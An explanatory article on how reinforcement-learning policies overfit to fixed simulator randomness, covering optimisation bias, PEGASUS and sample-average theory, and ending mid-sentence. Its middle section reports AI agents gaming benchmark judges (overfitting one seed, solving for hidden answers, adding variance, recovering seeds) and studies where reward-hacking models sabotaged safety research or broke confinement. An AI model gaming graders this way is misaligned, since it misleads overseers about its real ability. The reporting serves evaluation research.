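# How reinforcement-learning policies overfit to the fixed randomness of simulated rewards

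## How a simulator turns a policy's behaviour into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for picking actions, by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network but sometimes an ordinary program. It acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high scores become more common. The score is called the *reward*. Researchers usually get it from a *simulator*, a program that models the consequences of the policy's actions, rather than from the real world. For robots, the usual reasons are that simulated practice is faster, cheaper and safer (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*).

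A simulator also repeats patterns that don't repeat in the real world, and a policy trained in it for millions of runs can learn them. The policy then scores well in training but badly elsewhere. This is *overfitting*, and it can happen even when the reward measures exactly what the designer cares about.

### A dispatcher for two servers

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which jobs arrive at random times and go to one of two equally fast servers. Most jobs are small and a few are enormous. At each arrival, the policy takes the lengths of the two queues as input and picks a server. The reward for each action is −τ × j, where τ is the time since the last action and j is the number of jobs in the queues. Every minute a job spends in a queue therefore lowers the total reward,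 so the policy with the shortest average completion time gets the highest total. One complete run is called an *episode*, and we will assume it covers one simulated day.

Engineers train real schedulers in much the same way. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes Decima, a neural network that learned in a simulator to divide a computing cluster among incoming jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheduler for a factory floor with six machines.

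The random arrivals come from a pseudorandom generator, a routine that produces a long stream of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same stream. Gymnasium's *Env* page documents the standard programming interface, in which a command named reset starts each episode and accepts a seed. The page advises programmers to pass a seed once, right after they create the simulator, "and then never again". A programmer who passes 7 at every reset gets the same day of jobs every time.

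A *scenario* is one complete setting of everything the policy does not control: the start state, the physical parameters, and every random event. For the dispatcher, it is the full list of the day's jobs with their arrival times and sizes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a random simulator could, in theory, be treated as a deterministic one with the seed as an extra input. In this view, the policy and the scenario together determine the score.

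### The score that matters and the score in training

Write θ for everything adjustable in the policy, ξ for a scenario, and R(θ, ξ) for the total reward that policy θ earns in scenario ξ. The designer wants a high average over all the days that the dispatcher will ever meet:

J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)]

Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, state the goal of reinforcement learning in this form, with ξ standing for random start states and random events. Nobody can compute the average over all possible days, so the training algorithm works with n of them:

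Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [R(θ, ξ₁) + R(θ, ξ₂) + … + R(θ, ξₙ)]

For a policy chosen in advance, Ĵₙ is an unbiased estimate of J, provided that the n days are a fair sample. It is no longer unbiased for a trained policy, because training searches for the θ that scores best on those particular days, and some of that score is luck. Muratore and colleagues define the resulting *optimisation bias* as E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ), the average amount by which the best score on n scenarios exceeds the best score achievable over all scenarios. They prove that this bias is never negative and that the expected best score never rises as n grows.

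An invented day shows how luck can affect the reward. Let n = 1, and let seed 7 produce a ten-minute job at minute 0, a sixty-minute job at minute 1, and then twenty one-minute jobs, one per minute. A sensible policy sends each job to the server with less work left. It puts the sixty-minute job on the empty server 2, so all the small jobs queue behind the ten-minute job on server 1, and each finishes nine minutes after it arrives. The average completion time is 11.4 minutes. A second policy assigns jobs by arrival time, sending those from minutes 0 and 1 to server 1 and all later ones to server 2. The long job now has to wait, but each small job finishes in one minute, and the average drops to 4.5 minutes. Training on seed 7 will therefore favour the second policy, which is the better of the two for that particular sequence of jobs.

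Now suppose seed 8 produces twenty-two jobs of two minutes each, one per minute. The sensible policy averages 2.0 minutes, while the clock rule averages 10.7 because it sends twenty of the jobs to the same server.

Seed 7 is a *training scenario*, which supplies the reward used for optimisation. Seed 8 is a *held-out scenario*, which the designer uses neither to train policies nor to choose between them. Anyone who trains ten dispatchers and keeps the one that does best on seed 8 has started to train on seed 8. The *generalisation gap* is the average training score minus the average held-out score. If the score is the negative of the average completion time, the clock rule has a gap of −4.5 − (−10.7) = 6.2 minutes.

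The sensible policy has a gap of −9.4 because seed 8 is an easier day. A gap measured from one training day and one held-out day means very little. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested on 100 held-out seeds in all their experiments. Even a well-measured gap needs to be read alongside the held-out score because, as the *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* warns, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The held-out score also depends on how the policy selects its actions. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a game-playing policy that scored 5.1 times chance on held-out levels when it sampled its actions, and below chance when it always took its top-rated one.

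A policy can follow the clock rule only if its inputs indicate the time. Mao and colleagues' dispatcher receives only queue lengths, which makes a day harder to memorise, though a distinctive run of queue lengths can still identify the point in the day. Tang and colleagues give their scheduler the current event time as "useful global context". This is a reasonable input, but if the same day kept recurring, it would also let the scheduler look up actions in a memorised timetable.

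### Three things that can stay fixed

The training average differs from the true objective in three ways. It uses a limited set of scenarios, those scenarios come from a generator that somebody wrote, and it uses the simulator's R, which may differ from the real-world reward. The scenario set, the generator and the simulator's R can each stay fixed, and the remedies have little in common.

Reusing seeds makes the simulator replay the same few days. Fresh seeds fix this, because the clock rule scores lower than the sensible one once seeds 8, 9 and 10 enter the average. Zhang and colleagues observed this overfitting with a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The policy overfitted with very few training seeds, but with five or more it hit boxes in positions not used in training. When they put out five boxes, only one of which counted, the policy still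 overfitted with 100 training seeds. The number of seeds that is enough for one task is therefore a poor guide to how many another needs. Mao and colleagues also found that training on an unlimited supply of input sequences eventually beat training on ten, but their two versions also used different learning methods, so the number of sequences may not explain the whole difference.

**Narrow coverage.** *Coverage* is how much of the range of situations the policy will meet appears in the training scenarios. Suppose the generator always spaces jobs 75 seconds apart on average. A million fresh seeds then give a million quiet days. The Decima researchers ran this experiment, testing on a workload with a job every 45 seconds on average:

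| Scheduler | Average job completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best hand-tuned rule | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained at 45-second spacing | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained at 75-second spacing | 104.8 |
| Decima, trained on a mix of spacings | 82.3 |
| Decima, trained on the mix and told the spacing | 76.6 |

The spread around each figure is large, between 23 and 38 seconds, but the ordering makes sense. The policy trained on quiet days did worse than the hand-tuned rule. It had not memorised any particular day, because Decima's training drew many random arrival sequences. Training with a wider generator helped. Such narrowness is often easy to miss because it sits in a list of settings. Tang and colleagues' more realistic generator makes 85% of jobs short and 15% long, with one fast machine among six, so no seed will produce a day with two fast machines.

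**Simulator quirks.** A *quirk* is a regularity or error of the simulator that is absent from the real task and that a policy can exploit. Decima, for example, learned to put off large jobs until the simulation stopped. This was the best strategy because every training episode ended at a predictable moment and the reward ignored jobs still unfinished then. On a real cluster, where jobs keep arriving, some jobs would have waited forever. New seeds change the jobs but not when the episode ends, so the researchers had to change the simulator itself to end each episode at a random, unpredictable moment.

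Omissions from a simulator also shape what the policy learns. On the real cluster, moving a worker process from one job to another takes two or three seconds of start-up time, which Decima's simulator includes. When the researchers removed this delay, Decima learned to move workers between jobs readily. A simulator that omitted the delay by mistake would have produced the same habit on every seed. Tang and colleagues' model omits machine set-up and transport times, a common simplification, so its reward doesn't discourage moves that would be slow in a real factory.

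*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls it inevitable that a strong optimiser will find and exploit a simulator's smallest inaccuracies. Simulator errors can also make a good policy score badly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated robot that places a can correctly in a basket. The physics software then computes an overlap between the can and the basket wall and accelerates the can from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step, which the benchmark records as a failure by the robot.

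The usual check, testing a policy on held-out seeds, detects only overfitting to reused seeds. A policy that has adapted to quiet days or to a fixed closing time will do just as well on held-out days from the same generator and simulator, so the generalisation gap will be close to zero. Testers need scenarios from outside the generator to detect narrow coverage, and a different simulator or the real system to detect a simulator quirk. *Physical AI* (2026) gives similar advice for robotics. It recommends identifying the kind of mismatch before changing anything, because each kind needs its own remedy. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, Google's engineers made both checks on a job-placement rule that a language-model system had written. They scored the rule in a simulator on historical workloads, tested it on unseen recent workloads, and measured its effect in the data centres after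 deployment, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

### Why designers fix randomness anyway

A fixed seed is usually deliberate, and the best reason for it is to reduce noise in the reward. A good decision can earn a poor reward because a burst of large jobs happens to follow it. In the two-server problem, the best policy is to pick the shorter queue, yet Mao and colleagues found that a standard training algorithm struggled to learn it. They then replayed each arrival sequence several times and compared every run with the average for that sequence, so that luck in the arrivals no longer affected the comparison. The variance of the training signal fell 50-fold, and the reward on unseen sequences rose by 33%. Decima uses the same method, and on a heavily loaded cluster the reduction in noise made average completion times about twice as good. Both systems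 replayed each sequence only a few times before replacing it, so the policy had little chance to memorise it.

Fairness between policies is a related motive. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for data-centre scheduling, scores every policy on 24-hour episodes with five seeds and holds the job arrivals and outdoor temperatures the same for all of them, so that no policy wins by drawing an easy day; how much precision such *common random numbers* buy depends on how similarly the policies respond to the same luck. (The workload behind those episodes is a single 24-hour slice of an eight-day record, so the comparison is fair but its coverage is thin.)

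Fixing the randomness also makes runs reproducible. ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* explains that in that robot simulator, the same seed reproduces the same object shapes and textures. A programmer needs the same cup to find out why a robot dropped it. Limited computing time is another reason to fix the randomness. A search that tries 10,000 candidate policies on 100 days each must simulate a million days, so it is tempting to use only five days per policy.

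### Two problems that look similar

A reward can favour the wrong behaviour in every scenario. Decima learned different policies when rewarded for a short average completion time and when rewarded for finishing the whole batch early. Under the second reward, many jobs finished together at the end, because only the last job's finish time counted. If users wanted their own results quickly, that reward would be wrong on every simulated or real day, and neither new seeds nor a perfect simulator would help. In the notation above, the error is in the R of J. The distinction between a wrong reward and overfitting to fixed randomness is not always sharp. The fixed closing time caused harm only because the reward ignored unfinished jobs, and one could fairly call that a flaw in the reward.

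The word "seed" causes the other confusion, because the training algorithm also has a seed, which sets its random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions it tries out. Changing only this seed may lead to a quite different policy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one measured effect of training was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with different seeds, so a single run could have suggested either a positive or a negative effect. The training seed can also affect how well a policy transfers from simulation to real hardware. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some training runs produced a robot policy that rotated a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but depended on timing too exact for real hardware. Runs with other seeds produced policies that transferred better.

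More training runs show how much results vary with the learner's randomness, but they don't help when a policy has memorised its scenarios, since every run may memorise the same ones. Published work does not always separate the learner's randomness from the simulator's. Mania and colleagues derive the seeds for their learner and all their simulator copies from one integer, which they call "the random seed", so the hundred random seeds in their evaluation are a hundred training runs, each with many scenarios.

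## A walking controller scored on one reused seed

In July 2026 ByteDance released a benchmark of 134 long tasks for AI agents, which here means language models that can write programs, run them and read the results. The accompanying paper, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on agents that raised their scores while the benchmark was being built without getting better at the task. One of these cases is a nearly pure example of overfitting to a single seed.

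The task was to train a controller for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with four motorised joints. At every time step the controller receives 24 numbers, including joint angles and ten distance readings, and returns four motor commands. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* lists two versions, a normal one with slightly uneven ground and a "Hardcore" one with ladders, stumps and pitfalls. The seed determines where the obstacles are. A walker earns a little over 300 points for reaching the far end and loses 100 for falling and a small amount for motor effort, according to the project page *BipedalWalker v2*. EnvPool's *Box2D* page counts Hardcore as solved at 300 points within 2,000 time steps.

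The agent could train the controller by any method that didn't use ready-made policies or outside reinforcement-learning libraries. It then submitted the controller to a scoring program called the judge. In the terms used so far, the controller is the policy and the agent does the job of the training algorithm.

The judge under development ran one deterministic episode, so every submission ran on the same terrain. One run scored 301.5 points in Hardcore on the judge's seed, which counts as solving it. Across 100 local episodes, it averaged about 12 points, roughly what a walker earns by covering a little over a third of the course and then falling. Chance in the 100 episodes can't explain this generalisation gap of about 290 points, because if scores lie between about −100 and 300, the standard error of the average is at most about 20 points.

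### Fitting a seed without seeing it

The agent did not need to know the seed to overfit to it. Suppose a controller scores 140, and the agent lengthens the stride slightly, resubmits and gets 155. The single episode is deterministic, so the old controller would have scored exactly 140 again. The extra 15 points must therefore come from the longer stride, and the agent keeps it. The longer stride may be better on any terrain, or it may only place a foot just past one particular pit, but the score is the same either way. After enough rounds, the agent has maximised Ĵ₁, the average over a single scenario. The lack of noise makes a fixed seed attractive for honest training, but here it has also made the overfitting quicker.

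An agent can also work out which seed the judge uses and then practise on its own copy of the simulator, which has no submission limit. Zhu and colleagues write that the single episode let agents infer the seed, but they don't report how the 301.5-point run did this. Another run used search instead of learning to tune a small hand-coded controller directly against the judge's formula.

Detailed feedback can reveal even more than a terrain. In a fluid-dynamics task from the same appendix, the judge returned the size of the error on each hidden test case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used those errors as equations to solve for the hidden answers. Its lookup table of those answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165.

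For tasks with random events, the team fixed the problem by scoring each submission over a hidden set of many seeds. A change that helps on one terrain and hurts on the rest now lowers the score, and a controller like the 301.5-point one would score somewhere near 12. The team also made feedback less detailed, capped the number of submissions and added waiting times between them. These measures make overfitting to the hidden seeds slower, but an agent that gets enough scores back can still overfit to them gradually. In the finished benchmark, five models averaged between 17.5 and 23.3 on the walking task, which is scored from 0 to 100 rather than in the walker's own points.

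The team describes the cases in the appendix as "development diagnostics, not official model results". It found them while building and deliberately stress-testing the tasks, and it revised or excluded the affected ones. The cases show that a one-seed judge's score can be this misleading, but they don't measure how often any particular model exploits such a judge.

### Fresh randomness with the best score kept

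Giving every submission a new seed instead can also fail, as the appendix's NetHack case shows. One agent had to write a program that plays NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for each play. The agent removed a fixed random seed, presumably from its own program, after recognising that more variable results would improve its chance of a favourable evaluation. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

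When only the best score counts, a more variable program can beat one with a higher average. In an invented example, program A scores 600 every time, while program B scores 475 in 99 games out of 100 and 1,500 in the other, for an average of about 485. A is the better choice for anyone who wants a good NetHack player. But if each program is judged by its best score in 311 attempts, A finishes with 600 and B has a 96% chance of finishing with 1,500. The best of many noisy scores overstates a policy's quality, as the section on PEGASUS explains. Here the agent also had a reason to make its program's scores noisier.

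When every submission is scored on the same seed, an agent can keep submitting until it finds a policy that suits that one scenario. If each submission gets fresh seeds but only the best score counts, the agent can instead resubmit the same policy until it draws a favorable scenario. Averaging each submission's score over many games reduces the gain from resubmitting but doesn't eliminate it. The average of 25 independent games varies a fifth as much as the score of a single game. EdgeBench plots each agent's best score so far, so its protection against lucky scores depends on how many seeds go into each score and how many submissions it allows. Scoring the winning submission again on new seeds would remove the advantage it got from luck.

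### Recoverable seeds and predictable rounds

A hidden seed may also be recoverable from the random events it produces. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built an audit called HackDetect, in which a language model examines the records of a finished run. The model can count a score as misleading only if it cites evidence that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the scorer gave credit for it.

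One of their examples is a *bandit* task, a game with several options whose average payouts are unknown. A good player has to divide its turns between trying options and using the best one found so far. The task's simulator used an ordinary pseudorandom generator whose seed could be discovered. An agent identified the seed, rebuilt the generator, recovered the hidden payouts and picked the best option in every round. The score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0. The researchers built this case to test whether their audit could explain such a shortcut, so it doesn't show how often agents do this unprompted.

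The usual held-out test could miss this shortcut. A program with one seed written into it will fail when the seed changes, but one that works out the seed while it runs can use the shortcut with any seed in its search range, so its generalisation gap will be close to zero. It exploits the generator's predictability, which is a simulator quirk and not a case of too few scenarios. Another constructed probe, in which the task was to work out from data which variables cause which, had a similar quirk because its generator always listed causes before their effects. A program that assumed this order scored 0.639, up from 0.018, and new seeds would not have changed the order.

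The Core Wars case comes from a benchmark run by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. In Core Wars, small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer's memory, and the task was to write one robust warrior. Each warrior faced each opponent in a deterministic block of 100 rounds and could carry some memory from one round to the next. The agent identified this structure and wrote a warrior that alternates between two prepared strategies in the early rounds, counts which one wins more, and uses that one for the rest of the block.

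Shao and colleagues consider the score misleading because it depends on the fixed format. That is debatable, since adapting to an opponent is a skill and the evaluation itself provided the memory. Their claim that the warrior would not carry over to a different opponent also seems too strong, because a warrior that tests two strategies could do so against any opponent that stays the same for long enough. It would lose its advantage if the memory were wiped between rounds. The researchers give no score for a warrior without the shortcut, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

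Of the 352 misleading runs in the audits with complete coverage, 303 involved answers that the agent could find ready-made, and only 7 involved a predictable generator. The true number of predictable-generator runs may be higher, because the researchers rate this kind of shortcut as the hardest to detect. Code that uses it looks like a competent solution and opens no forbidden file.

### Drifting into an exploit and reasoning towards one

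When Zhang and colleagues trained a throwing arm on few seeds, it gradually memorised box positions through many small adjustments to its network's weights. Nothing in its training dealt with how the score was produced.

A language-model agent can exploit fixed randomness more directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such models can reason about how they are evaluated. The NetHack agent drew a conclusion about variance and changed its program to suit, and the Core Wars agent tuned its warrior against the exact command that the grader would run. Such an agent may need only a few trials, and it can look for another weakness once a designer has fixed the first. Adding seeds makes memorising harder for a network, but it does little against a program that reconstructs the generator. However, deliberate exploitation often leaves evidence in the agent's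 messages and code, whereas drift may show up only as a gap between scores.

The two can also occur together. An agent that honestly tries to improve a walker, and keeps every change that raises the judge's score, will gradually overfit the walker to the terrain that judge uses, just as a network would. The 301.5-point controller could have come about this way. A high score on one seed and a low average on others are evidence of overfitting, but not evidence that the agent intended it.

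### Whether rewarded exploits spread

Exploiting a reward matters more when the model is still in training, because the reward then reinforces whatever produced the exploit. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of this in its production training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises that study and describes an attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could fail it, and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. Telling the models during training that such cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the models continued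 to cheat.

The study is limited as evidence here because the researchers told the model about the cheats, either in the prompt or in earlier training documents, and the cheats fooled tests rather than fitting random seeds. Anthropic's models and training methods are also private, so outsiders have rebuilt the experiment with open models, with mixed results. Golechha and colleagues trained four models and consistently saw cheating, but saw wider misbehaviour only in some evaluations. One of their most misaligned models fabricated a violation to frame a human colleague in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions. Jose and Stastny found that cheating clearly spread to wider misbehaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model, and that telling the model cheating was acceptable prevented the spread. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from that remedy.

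In a later Anthropic experiment that used stronger pressure, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its confinement and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of research sabotage.

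Golechha and colleagues suspect that memorisation contributed to their own weaker results. Their environments contained only three cheats, so a model could learn each one separately without acquiring a general habit of seeking reward. If they are right, training on a wider variety of exploitable scenarios would stop a model from memorising individual cheats but might teach it to look for cheats everywhere. The 80-environment result is consistent with this idea but doesn't confirm it, because that experiment also used a different model and different training.

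## PEGASUS: fixing the random numbers on purpose

The judge in the walking task reused a single scenario, and the agent could keep submitting until its walker suited that terrain. Reusing the same randomness can be sound with more scenarios and simpler policies. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) proposed drawing a set of scenarios once and scoring every candidate policy on it throughout training. Ng and Jordan proved that, under certain conditions, the policy that scores best on the set will be nearly the best policy overall.

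### Random numbers as an input

An ordinary simulator takes a state and an action, calls a random number generator and returns the next state. Ng and Jordan move the generator outside the simulator, which becomes a function g(s, a, p) of the state s, the action a and a random number p between 0 and 1 that the programmer supplies. These three inputs fully determine the next state. For a robot that slips on one step in three, g returns "slipped" if p is at most 1/3 and "moved forward" otherwise. Most existing simulators need little rewriting, because they already compute the next state from the numbers the generator returns.

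Training then has four steps:

1. Draw n start states and, for each one, a list of H random numbers, one per time step. A start state and its list make one scenario. (Ng and Jordan write m for the number of scenarios, but n matches the notation used so far.)
2. Run the policy in each scenario for H steps, using up one number from the list at each step, and add up the rewards.
3. Average the n totals to get Ĵₙ(θ).
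4. Change the policy and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same start states and lists, until the average stops rising.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ < 1, so a run can stop after H steps with little error.

The gain is that Ĵₙ has become an ordinary function of θ without noise, so a standard optimiser can climb towards its maximum.

### What the guarantee says

Call the set of all policies that the search could return the policy class. Ng and Jordan show that if n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

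|Ĵₙ(θ) − J(θ)| ≤ ε for every policy θ in the class.

It matters that the bound holds for every policy in the class at once, because a search favours policies whose averages are too high. The winner's true score is then within 2ε of the best in the class, since the winner's training score is at most ε too high and the best policy's is at most ε too low.

When the policy chooses between two actions, the required n is at most a polynomial in R_max/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and d. Here R_max is the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ) is large when distant rewards matter, and d is the *VC dimension* of the policy class. The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any set of scenarios. Essentially the same result holds for any finite number of actions.

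The required n does not depend on the number of states or on how complicated the simulated world is, so a simple policy for a huge warehouse needs no more scenarios than an equally simple policy for a small one. An earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng had a similar guarantee, but it built trees of possible futures whose size grew exponentially with the length of the run.

With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class is no longer enough to prevent overfitting. Ng and Jordan's counterexample is a game with one random step that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the player does, so every policy is worth 0. The policies are about as simple as possible, since each always takes the same action. But the simulator gives each action its own set of losing random numbers, made up of intervals that cover half the range from 0 to 1. Every such set whose intervals have rational endpoints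 belongs to some action. However many random numbers are drawn for training, some action's losing set misses them all, and the policy that takes this action scores +1 in every training scenario. If every action instead lost when the random number was at most 0.5, the simulator would describe the same game, but all the policies would tie on any training set.

For infinite action sets, the guarantee therefore needs conditions on the policies and the simulator together. Small changes in the state must cause only limited changes in the next state and the reward, and small changes in the random numbers must cause only limited changes in the next state. The family of state changes that the policies can produce must also have limited complexity. The required n then also grows polynomially with the number of state variables and the number of random numbers per step.

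*Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) replaced the smoothness conditions with a limit on computation. If the policy has k adjustable numbers, and the policy, the simulator and the reward each need at most τ arithmetic operations per step, the required n grows in proportion to k × τ × H, apart from a logarithmic factor. The paper describes this as independent of the number of state variables, but τ usually depends on that number. In the paper's example of a linear system, τ grows roughly with its square. The paper also constructs a policy class that is very simple by the usual measure, but for which no method of choosing a policy from simulated scores works. This can happen because a run applies the policy repeatedly to its own results, so even a simple rule can produce complicated behaviour.

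### A gridworld, a bicycle and a helicopter

Ng and Jordan first tested the method on a problem small enough that they could check every policy. A simulated agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and loses a point per step until it reaches the opposite corner. It observes only which neighbouring squares contain walls, so there are eight possible observations. A policy assigns one of four directions to each observation, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. The agent moves in a random direction 20% of the time. The researchers scored all the policies on the same n scenarios, kept the highest-scoring one, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. Surprisingly few scenarios were enough to find good policies, and the chosen policy's true value approached the best possible as n grew.

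They then made the simulator needlessly complex. For each pair of state and action, they picked a whole number between 1 and 1,000, multiplied p by it and kept only the fractional part. The result is still a uniform random number, so the task was the same, but the winning policies were slightly worse. This is probably because the policies no longer all got the same random pushes at the same time steps. In the plain simulator, a p of at most 0.05 pushes the agent upwards wherever it is and whatever it tries to do. In the scrambled version, the same p can have different effects on policies that are in different squares or try different moves, which gives the search more chances to pick a policy that was just lucky.

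Programmers can accidentally scramble a simulator in a similar way. Suppose the dispatcher's simulator draws job sizes and server faults from one stream of random numbers. If a policy causes one extra draw, every later number shifts, and the policy is then tested on different jobs and faults from the other policies. Using separate streams for jobs and faults prevents this.

The bicycle experiment used a simulator by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a rider has to reach a goal a kilometre away without falling over. The policy controls the torque on the handlebars and the rider's lean, and the randomness is a disturbance added to the lean. Ng and Jordan computed each of the two actions from fifteen hand-chosen features of the state, using thirty weights in all, and trained on only 30 scenarios. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The worst of the 500 rides covered about 1.07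 km. Randløv and Alstrøm's policies often took winding routes, so their reported rides were about 7 km long, with a single best of 1.7 km. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed randomness, since the two teams also used different kinds of policy.

In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues recorded a human pilot flying a 3.6-metre Yamaha helicopter and used 339 seconds of the data to fit a simulator that included randomness. Their policy was a small neural network with hand-chosen connections, and they scored it on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each, with the random numbers fixed. One of their two search methods changed the weights at random and kept any change that raised the score, much like what the agent in the walking task could do, but with 30 scenarios instead of one. The policy kept the helicopter stable in the air on its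 first real flight, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed. The team then extended it to fly three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition. *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* describes another controller, trained on a model of flight data, that kept a real helicopter hovering upside down.

When Ng and colleagues drew new random numbers for each evaluation, their search found no reasonable controller. They give no figures for this, and the result applies to their search methods rather than to fresh randomness in general, since Decima and many later systems learned while training on changing scenarios. The guarantee covers only the simulated helicopter. A crash would have cost about $70,000, so the team also checked the simulator's predictions against flight data it had not used for fitting.

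### Why the best training score is too high

Ng and Jordan took the word "scenario" from operations research, where people plan inventories, power grids and delivery fleets. Researchers there also draw a sample of possible futures, keep it fixed, and find the plan that does best on it. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, call this *sample average approximation* and list older names for it, including "sample-path optimization". The main alternative, *stochastic approximation*, uses new random draws at every step of the search.

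In one example, a seller buys stock at 5 per unit, sells it at 6 and gets 1 for each unit left over. Demand is random with an average of 10. An unsold unit loses four times what a sold unit earns, so the best order is only 2.23 units, with an expected profit of 1.07. On a sample of ten demands, the best order appeared to be 1.46 units, with a profit of 1.11, but the true expected profit from that order is 0.95.

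The sample therefore overstated the chosen order's profit by 0.16. Of this, 0.04 is the amount by which the sample profit exceeded the best achievable profit, and 0.12 is the profit lost by ordering the wrong amount. The same split works for any trained policy. Write θ̂ for the policy that wins on the sample and θ* for the truly best one:

Ĵₙ(θ̂) − J(θ̂) = [Ĵₙ(θ̂) − J(θ*)] + [J(θ*) − J(θ̂)]

The first bracket, averaged over all possible samples, is the optimisation bias. The second bracket is the real loss from training on a sample, which is never negative.

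Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, give short proofs that the bias is never negative and never grows with n. They write about minimising costs, but the argument is the same for rewards. Take any policy θ. The best score on a sample is at least as high as the score of θ on that sample. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ). This holds for every θ, including the best one, so

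E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ).

This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

To see why more scenarios can't increase the bias, compare three scenarios with two. If a policy scores a, b and c in the three scenarios, then

(a + b + c)/3 = (1/3) · [(a + b)/2 + (a + c)/2 + (b + c)/2].

A policy's score on three scenarios is the average of its scores on the three possible pairs. Training on all three produces one policy for every pair. Training on each pair separately could produce a different policy for each, so the average of the best scores on the pairs is at least as high as the best score on all three. The expected best score on three scenarios is therefore no higher than on two, and the same argument works for n + 1 and n.

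Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to "inside information". With one scenario, the search in effect chooses a policy using the day's events in advance, as with the clock rule that suited seed 7 so well. The bias is an average over samples, so a single sample can still give an estimate that is too low. When Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan used 30 demands, the best profit was 0.84, well below the true 1.07. Muratore and colleagues brought these results into reinforcement learning and used them to build SPOTA, a stopping rule for robot training.

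### Ten thousand equally good policies

The proofs give the direction of the bias but not its size. Suppose a search compares 10,000 policies that are all equally good, with a true score of 0. In each scenario, every policy's score differs from 0 by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With one scenario, the top policy scores 3.85σ on average, the expected maximum of 10,000 such draws. Averaging over n scenarios divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, so with 100 scenarios the top policy scores about 0.39σ on average. Its expected score on new scenarios is still 0.

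| Scenarios per policy | Best of 100 policies | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51σ | 3.85σ | 4.86σ |
| 10 | 0.79σ | 1.22σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.49σ |
| 1,000 | 0.08σ | 0.12σ | 0.15σ |

An engineer who saves time by testing 10,000 dispatchers on five days each should expect the winner to look 1.72σ too good.

In this example the misleading score does no harm, because all the policies are equally good. If one of them were truly better by 0.5σ, a search using one scenario would select it only about once in 1,600 searches, because some other policy would nearly always get a higher score by luck. With 100 scenarios, the search would select it more than 80% of the time.

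Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, note that the bias tends to be larger when many solutions are optimal or nearly so, as they are here. The example is also harsher than usual because it treats each policy's noise as independent. Policies that face the same scenarios usually share some of their noise, and the shared part can't change which policy scores highest. If 90% of the variance is common to all the policies, the excess with 100 scenarios falls from 0.39σ to 0.12σ. This favors fixed scenarios, because drawing new ones for each candidate makes the noise independent again.

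### How many scenarios are enough

For a finite class of N policies, a standard bound gives a rough answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows. If total rewards lie in a range of width c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's training average is within

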